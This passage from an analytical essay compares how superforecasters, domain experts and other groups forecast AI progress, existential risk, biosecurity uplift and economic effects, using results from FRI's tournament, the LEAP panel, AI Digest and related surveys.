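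The two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's estimates tended to be about research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A long war between major powers would also have changed their estimates considerably. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI progress mattered little to either group. Even perfect forecasts on these subjects from an economist and an engineer on the team could therefore leave the main disagreement almost unchanged.

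For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Skeptics, most of them superforecasters, would change their forecasts a lot if superforecasters became more worried by 2030, and concerned participants would do the same if alignment researchers became less worried. Neither group would move nearly as much if the other side changed its mind. People may reasonably expect their peers to change their minds only in response to strong new evidence, so this pattern needn't reflect tribal loyalty. But it does suggest that, in a mixed team, other superforecasters are the people most likely to persuade a superforecaster.

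The 5% figure has two limitations. The researchers asked about one question at a time, and several surprises in the same direction could move people much further. The figure also depends on people predicting how they would react to evidence, and Karger knows of no good data on whether people can do this.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The skeptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

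FRI concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. But the thousand-year question also counted outcomes that the original question left out, such as very low human well-being or the death of half the population. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the broader definition rather than the longer period.

The two groups also seem to have disagreed about method. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and was more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an unfamiliar conclusion. The skeptics' approach worked well for superforecasters in geopolitics, but nobody knows whether it also works for a technology that might break with past trends.

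### Agreement and accuracy

These results don't show that mixed teams fail, because FRI measured whether people came to agree, and people can agree on a wrong answer. If the debate had persuaded the experts to lower their forecast to 0.38%, the forecasts might have become less accurate. Lasting disagreement may even help a pooled forecast if the two groups err in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the tournament questions that have since resolved.

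Neither study had a control group for its long-run forecasts. To isolate the effect of mixing, FRI would have had to randomly assign some superforecasters and experts to keep working only with their own group and the rest to join mixed teams, with the same hours and prizes. It could then have compared how much their forecasts changed on the long-run questions and, once the answers were known, how accurate they were on the short-run ones. The adversarial collaboration is even less suited to measuring the effect of mixing, because its organizers chose people for their opinions. Its skeptics included two domain experts, and the effect of being a superforecaster can't be separated from the effect of being a skeptic.

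FRI has partly moved away from long discussions. Karger said it decided to survey about 100 experts for a later study of nuclear risk, instead of bringing people together for four months, because the first forecasts in the tournament had been so close to the last. A survey is a sensible way to find out what experts think, but it can't show whether they would forecast better after working with superforecasters. The tournament didn't settle that question either.

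## AI forecasts that have come due: experts against superforecasters

Some of the tournament's 172 questions had early deadlines, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of them. These covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Experts and superforecasters had answered the same questions in 2022, so this is a rare chance to compare the two groups' accuracy on AI as well as their opinions.

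### Equal overall but not on AI

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost the same accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

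The two groups were nearly tied overall, but their accuracy differed by subject. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Experts were less accurate on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tons from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

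In these examples, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Averaging the two groups' medians would not have produced the best forecast in either climate example. On hydrogen, the midpoint of $4.00 would have missed by $3.50, while the superforecasters missed by $3.00.

### What an equal mix would have scored

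The largest surprises were in AI. Language models did much better than most participants expected on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages of text. Then, in July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The first two columns below give the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the third gives their simple average. The bottom row scores these forecasts on the one-outcome scale, treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event.

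| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.584 | 0.819 | 0.695 |

The mix is more accurate than the superforecasters but less accurate than the experts. Giving the superforecasters any weight would have made the combined forecast worse than the experts' alone, because the average product of the two groups' errors (0.688) is larger than the experts' mean squared error (0.584).

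All four events happened, so both groups could err only by giving probabilities that were too low. Superforecasters gave each event between a quarter and a half of the probability that experts gave it, so averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have beaten the experts alone. A mix could have done so if superforecasters had been more confident than experts on one or two of the events.

Extremizing the mixed forecasts would have made them much worse. All four mixed probabilities are below 50%, so extremizing pushes them toward zero. Squaring the odds, which was the right adjustment for an engineer and an economist with separate evidence, lowers the 15% for MATH to 3% and raises the mean score from 0.695 to 0.884, which is worse than the superforecasters scored alone. Experts and superforecasters agreed that these outcomes were unlikely, but their agreement was a poor reason for more confidence.

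These Brier scores exaggerate how badly everyone did. The three benchmark questions asked for a score rather than a yes or no, so a sensible forecaster would spread probability over many possible results. Choosing the event after the fact also favors whoever expected the most progress. The raw probabilities are still informative, because experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did, but 0.584 is not comparable with the Brier scores from the Good Judgment Project.

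The two groups' shared error may have come partly from expecting slow growth in spending. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts for the cost of training AI models with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and experts 6% to 20%. Over five years, spending more than quadruples at 34% a year but grows only about two and a half times at 20%. Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have produced a figure above 20%, which is well below Epoch's lowest estimate. However, Epoch's range was itself an estimate, and about a third of these "experts" specialized in neither AI nor existential risk.

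### An earlier contest on the same benchmarks

Participants in the tournament could have learned from a contest that had begun a year before. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June in each of the next four years. Two were MATH and MMLU. The others tested video recognition and how well vision systems cope with images altered to fool them. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

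Hypermind's forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 12.7% by the summer of 2022, but it reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thought that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He was judging from casual conversations, since hardly any researchers had written down a forecast. At least one person had told his group, which created MATH, that it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI models could do. Steinhardt also consulted some strong forecasters who focused on AI, and progress surprised them too.

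In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June. By then the best systems had scored 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as he did, or a little better. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was reasonable, but the MMLU result was far above the range its forecasters had considered likely.

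Steinhardt's reasoning shows how expert knowledge can inform a forecast. He had already called Hypermind's median of 72.5% for MMLU too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models should have been enough to reach about 74%. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement, such as further training on mathematics or better prompts, and estimated how many percentage points each might add. He could easily imagine a total gain of about 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data.

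But the Metaculus crowd did as well as this expert, though nobody had selected its members for expertise. Metaculus and Hypermind both relied mainly on general forecasters, yet their MMLU forecasts were further apart than Steinhardt's and Metaculus's. One Hypermind forecaster suspected that its traders were less informed and that its software made it hard to enter a wide range of possible scores. The software may also have displayed the current record, which could have anchored people who knew little about the subject. From two benchmarks in one year, we can conclude little more than that a group's label is a poor guide to its accuracy.

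The same person had taken part in the tournament, but skipped the MMLU question both times because they had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. Adding experts to a team therefore doesn't always add their knowledge, because the people with the best information about the next model often must keep it secret, and a forecast can reveal it.

### Whether the forecasts improved after the groups met

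Comparing the tournament forecasts people made before and after the organizers merged the teams would be the closest thing to a test of mixed teams. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results compares groups of people but doesn't break accuracy down by stage. Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views, so it seems unlikely that either group made the other much more accurate.

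On MATH, however, the superforecasters raised their forecasts a great deal. In the first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. At about that time, a model called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters' forecasts were still too low in the last stage, around October. The AI experts had given higher forecasts from the start, perhaps because they heard about Minerva sooner.

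This looks like the kind of gain a mixed team should produce, because experts notice an important result quickly and the generalists learn of it from them. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest in the later discussions and took it as a warning not to underestimate future progress. But Minerva was public, and superforecasters are good at following the news, so they would probably have raised their forecasts without experts on the team. There were no unmixed control teams, so we can't tell whether mixing produced the gain.

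If mixing experts and generalists helps mainly by spreading news, the benefit depends on how long the generalists would take to find the news themselves. When people revise their forecasts every month, the benefit might be a few weeks' head start. It could be larger in a survey that asks each person once, as long as the experts and generalists can talk before they answer.

### The record of simple trend forecasts

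A mixed team should also have to beat a formula. The institute tested a no-change forecast and a baseline that extends the recent trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either one.

The median of all participants' forecasts beat the individuals by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend baseline. The median combines forecasts from roughly equal numbers of superforecasters and experts, but the summary does not compare it with equally large pools of only one group, so the gain may come from size alone.

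The questions were also easy for the formulas. Many were about rare events that did not happen, such as the use of certain weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. But a no-change forecast can be far off on AI benchmarks. In early 2022, such a forecast for the next record on MATH would have been about 7%, even further from the actual 50.3% than Hypermind's forecast of 12.7%.

The trend baseline is harder to judge on AI because someone has to choose which trend to extend. Todd (2026) describes this problem in his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was not clear whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but progress followed the new one.

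A trend forecast also depends on the scale used to extend the trend. Todd had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a benchmark score goes from 5% to 10% in a year. A straight line gives 20% two years later, while continued doubling gives 40%. Doubling can't go on for long either, because no score can exceed 100%. An expert who knows how scores on similar benchmarks have grown could help a team choose between these methods, which may be more useful than the expert's own forecast of the final number.

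### Two opposite errors about AI and biology

Forecasters have also misjudged AI in biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

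The test is difficult even for specialists. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8% on the test. Most of the experts in the survey had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. But the question was also about how fast language models were improving, and people who know how hard virology is may find it harder to believe that a chatbot will soon be good at it. Adding superforecasters would not have corrected the error, since they expected a similar delay. Machine learning researchers might have helped more, but we can't tell from the survey.

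The lesson is not simply to expect more from AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomized trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, some with the internet alone and some with AI models as well. The forecasters predicted how many novices in each group would complete three core tasks. The median predictions were:

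| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Everyone expected too much of AI here, though the superforecasters came closest. An equal mix of the superforecasters' and virologists' medians gives a forecast that 28% of novices with AI would succeed. That is about 23 percentage points too high, compared with 11 for the superforecasters alone. As with the AI benchmarks, both groups erred in the same direction and the mix was worse than the better group, but this time the superforecasters were the better group.

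The samples were small, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time. They also scored everyone on 12 related questions. The 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

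Virologists may have misjudged the trial because they have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. They were far too optimistic even about novices without AI, so their error was not only about AI. The superforecasters were almost exactly right about those novices, which helped keep their error smaller for novices with AI. An organizer who had seen only the virology test might have raised all these forecasts, which would have made them worse.

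### AI professionals forecasting AI

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, better shows what a group that knows the field can do alone. At the start of 2025 it asked for forecasts for the end of that year, and 421 people answered. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

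| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
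| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Revenue is annualized. The starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.)

The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, usually by a wide margin. It was too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on the other four, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

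The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 was announced and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and the combined forecast was almost exactly right. The two groups were made up of similar people, and their medians bracketed the correct answer because they answered at different times.

The same group did much worse on revenue. The starting figure was partly out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the answer, compared with 70% to 87% on the benchmarks. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known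 for its very fast progress, put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion by Todd's account.

They also had trouble with questions about risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

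This pattern fits the idea that AI questions cross disciplines. People who work with AI were good at predicting what models could do on a test, but weaker on what customers would pay for or what the public would worry about. Adding economists or pollsters would not necessarily have helped. An economist might well have called even threefold growth too optimistic, which would have moved the average further from the truth. Outsiders seem more likely to have improved the forecast on public concern, where the AI professionals overestimated the change.

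The survey can't be compared fairly with the tournament. Survey respondents forecast one year ahead, while tournament participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed and looked two or three years ahead. No group of superforecasters answered the survey's questions. Most respondents were AI Digest's own readers, who had probably thought about AI progress more than most people in the field.

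Experts can be badly wrong about AI capabilities too. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

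In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between the experts' estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Other surveys give similar results. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% among all respondents and 0.18% among those who had best predicted the trial's results, a small difference given how widely the estimates varied. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later.

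A correlation near zero is weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because the participants in the tournament were about equally accurate and a relationship with something that hardly varies is difficult to detect. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI. Still, the near-zero correlation means there is no good basis yet for giving one side's long-run forecasts more weight.

Using only the AI questions, on which the more worried group did better, seems hasty. Expecting fast progress is a different forecast from expecting that progress to kill everyone, and the two groups disagreed about the second even when they assumed the same progress. Being right about the MATH benchmark is some reason to trust the experts on how capable AI will be in 2035, but much less reason to trust them on what it will do to humanity.

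### Few questions from one unusual period

The same advances in language models raised the scores on all four AI outcomes, so the outcomes are not independent tests. If the two groups were equally good, the experts would have a one in 16 chance of coming out ahead on all four questions were the questions unrelated, but a one in two chance if a single belief about the pace of progress settled them all.

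The institute also selected these examples of surprising AI progress from a larger set of resolved questions, which included other measures of AI. Benchmarks are an unusual subject for forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, that test questions leak into training data, and that companies optimize for well-known tests. An expert who knows this should predict higher scores even without expecting more useful AI. This may give experts an advantage on MMLU that they would not have on questions about employment or regulation.

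The shared bias may also change direction. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited in Open Philanthropy's review of the site's record, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. Since then, most errors have been underestimates. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including some from a newer panel of experts and superforecasters. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and not by much.

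Almost all the evidence that experts beat superforecasters on AI comes from a few years of fast progress, when the group that expected more progress was bound to look better. If progress had stalled in 2022 and none of the four outcomes had happened, the same probabilities would have produced the reverse order, with mean Brier scores of 0.014 for the superforecasters, 0.038 for the equal mix (again in the middle) and 0.076 for the experts.

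In advance, the best choice between the experts, the superforecasters and an equal mix depended on the chance of fast progress, judged fairly from the evidence in 2022. For simplicity, we assume that either all four outcomes would happen or none would. If the chance was above about 25%, the experts alone had the best expected score. If it was below about 17%, the superforecasters alone did. In between, the equal mix did better than both. The outcomes suggest that the chance was on the high side, but they can't rule out 20%, because events with a 20% chance happen regularly.

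More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will score better and an equal mix will again come second, but that would mostly be another result of the same fast progress in AI. Questions on climate, nuclear weapons and disease outbreaks resolve in the same year, and they should provide better evidence of whether either group is more accurate when surprises are not caused by AI.

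## What computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters predicted

Comparisons of experts with superforecasters treat all experts as one group. A team of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists is also mixed, and averaging their forecasts helps only if the disciplines make different errors. We can partly check this before any question resolves by comparing the groups' forecasts, because groups that give the same forecast will make the same error.

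### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people five or six questions about once a month and should continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. The 339 experts included 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

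Panelists answer separately, so LEAP can test pooled forecasts but not teams whose members discuss their forecasts. On most questions about quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. Superforecasters earn half as much as experts for each survey but spend about twice as long on it, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 44. Where the two groups agree, the superforecasters' extra effort may have made up for some of their lack of expertise.

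The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers, staff of leading AI companies and think tank researchers. Only about 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists on its recruitment lists took part, along with 11% of the policy specialists and 3.5% of the industry professionals. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original list but 28% of respondents, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as interest in AI forecasting.

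### How little the four fields differ

Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Four groups make six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. Only 32 of them, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. (The comparisons overlap a good deal, because the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions.)

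The number of significant differences fits a typical gap of about 0.09 standard deviations better than one of a quarter of a standard deviation. With about 65 people in each field, a true gap of a quarter of a standard deviation would be significant only about 30% of the time, so a lack of significant differences can mean that the groups were too small. But if all the gaps were that large, about 120 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant.

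Individual experts on the panel disagreed widely. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. To compare this disagreement with each expert's own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each expert's median and quartiles, then combined the curves into one distribution. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of its variance, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

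In a small team, a person's field is therefore a weak predictor of their forecasts. If two fields differ by 0.09 standard deviations on average, pairing an economist with a computer scientist instead of another economist increases the expected spread between their forecasts by less than 1%. Adding a second member still helps the team, but almost none of the benefit comes from that person being in a different field.

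The experts may be alike partly because of how the institute recruited them. It selected many of the economists for their work on AI and technology, and chose the policy specialists from organizations that work on AI. These people probably follow the same product releases and read some of the same papers. An economist who has never written about AI might disagree with computer scientists much more, but might also be less accurate.

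The gap between experts and superforecasters was larger, though still modest. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. These are some of the medians from the first four surveys, including those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*:

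| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2040 | 12% | 10% |
| AI-discovered share of recently approved drugs' US sales, 2040 | 25% | 45% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers, 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| Entry-level share of hiring at 15 top tech companies, 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |

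Averaging two forecasts gives a squared error that is lower than the mean of their separate squared errors by a quarter of the square of the gap between them. The medians for electricity were 2 percentage points apart, so the reduction is 1 squared point, which is negligible. For self-driving cars, the gap was 12 points and the reduction is 36 squared points. If the true share in 2030 is 14%, experts and superforecasters will each have missed by 6 points and their average will be exactly right. If it is 25%, the average will be worse than the experts' forecast.

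Superforecasters were generally more cautious than experts, but in drug discovery they expected far more from AI than experts did.

### A question about votes that looked like a question about probabilities

The institute's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains, writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in weeks or months. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but it had to correct its account of this prominent result.

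The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each of three scenarios in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to the question's framing in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and a commenter on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, described two errors in the reporting. First, a scenario can be the best match without having come true. Second, a predicted share of the vote is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean they have a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal discussed the second error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

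Two experts who agree entirely about AI could still give answers that differ by a factor of about two. In a hypothetical case, both think the rapid scenario has a 10% chance and that 80% of panelists would choose it if it came true. The first expects 5% of panelists to choose it if it doesn't come true, so her answer is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%, or 12.5%. The second expects 20%, so his answer is 26%.

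On November 25, 2025, the institute updated the launch post to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics were right, and the correction matters for comparing groups too. The average answer was 14% among superforecasters, 23% among experts and 26% among the public, but some of that difference may reflect what they think of the panel's judgment. The framing does have an advantage, since no official statistic will ever show whether progress was "rapid", while a vote can be counted and forecasters can be paid for predicting it. (The company that supplies the superforecasters has also disputed the institute's summary of a later survey, in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).)

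### Where disagreement about the economy comes from

Karger and colleagues avoided this problem in their March 2026 study by asking people for their own probabilities of similar scenarios. The five groups surveyed were economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each group forecast growth, productivity, labor force participation and wealth inequality in the United States for 2030 and 2050, first with everything considered and then assuming that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human, not how widely people use it.

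With everything considered, the median respondent in each of the five groups expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. How an organizer mixed the groups would make practically no difference on this question, because any average of their medians is also 2.5%.

The average economist gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4% chance, but many thought that slow adoption, an aging population and infrastructure shortages would limit its effects. Assuming rapid progress, economists forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year, a fall in labor force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households holding 80% of wealth. They disagreed much more about these conditional forecasts than about the unconditional ones.

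People's growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to separate these two sources of disagreement. In a simplified, hypothetical example, four economists consider only two scenarios, and all four expect 2% growth if progress is not rapid.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
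|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| B | 30% | 3% | 2.3% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |
| D | 30% | 8% | 3.8% |

Each overall forecast is the average of the growth rates, weighted by their probabilities. For D, that is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 2%, or 3.8%. The variance of the four forecasts, which measures their total disagreement, is 0.44 squared percentage points.

Next, suppose the four agreed on a 25% chance of rapid progress but kept their views about its effects. A and B would forecast 2.25%, C and D would forecast 3.5%, and the variance would fall only to 0.39. If they instead kept their original probabilities but agreed that rapid progress would mean 5.5% growth, their forecasts would be 2.7% or 3.05%, and the variance would fall to 0.03. Almost all their disagreement is therefore about the effects of AI, even though D thinks rapid progress is 1.5 times as likely as C does.

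Karger and colleagues found that the experts' real disagreement about long-run outcomes was also mainly about AI's effects. They present this as evidence against Cunningham (2025), who argued that disagreement about AI's economic impact comes mainly from disagreement about the pace of AI progress. They also found that differences between the groups were small compared with differences within them.

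However, the design may exaggerate how much of the disagreement is about AI's effects rather than its capabilities. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may still expect very different AI systems in 2045. Their forecasts for 2050 would then differ for that reason, but it would look like a disagreement about economics. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions would distort the result in a similar way. The result is therefore better evidence of what people disagree about once they agree on AI in 2030 than of whether capabilities matter in the long run.

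The finding complicates the plan to let computer scientists forecast capabilities and economists forecast their effects. Most of the disagreement would be in the economists' part, and a team with one economist would rely on one opinion from a very wide range. In the invented example, the team's forecast of growth under rapid progress would be either 3% or 8%, depending on which economist it hired. Such a team would probably gain more from a second or third economist than from another computer scientist, as long as the economists didn't all share the same bias.

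### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of LEAP's questions have reached their resolution dates, and AI has already passed the levels that panelists forecast for several later dates. The table compares median forecasts with what had happened by late 2026. The first two questions are about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
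|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | about 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by end of 2027 | 10% | about the same | about the same | solved in September 2026 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

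The first FrontierMath forecast was moderately too low. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the score would be above 41.3% at the end of 2025, and the actual score was just below that. The longer-range forecast was much further off. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level little more than a year after the survey. The underestimate was widespread, as three quarters of the experts had medians of 90% or less for 2030.

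The shared background information may have contributed to the error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that LEAP's panelists saw a current record of 19%, while the more accurate AI Digest survey counted o3's score of 24%. A low starting figure affects both economists and engineers, so averaging their forecasts doesn't remove its influence.

The panelists may also have underestimated how much work AI would assist with while overestimating how fast that share would grow. According to Todd, most of them expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was double the 2% that the survey gave as the share in late 2024. But a later draft of the underlying research put the late 2024 share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from that midpoint, the share grew by only about 40%.

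In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute noted that the 2026 question would resolve at 33% or higher. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%. His forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public.

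A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. When the survey began, the four leading models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three. A specialist who noticed this would have known that the record of 7% understated what AI could do, and could have told the other panelists if they had been talking to one another.

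The forecasts of company revenue were too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies, however, may have been too high.

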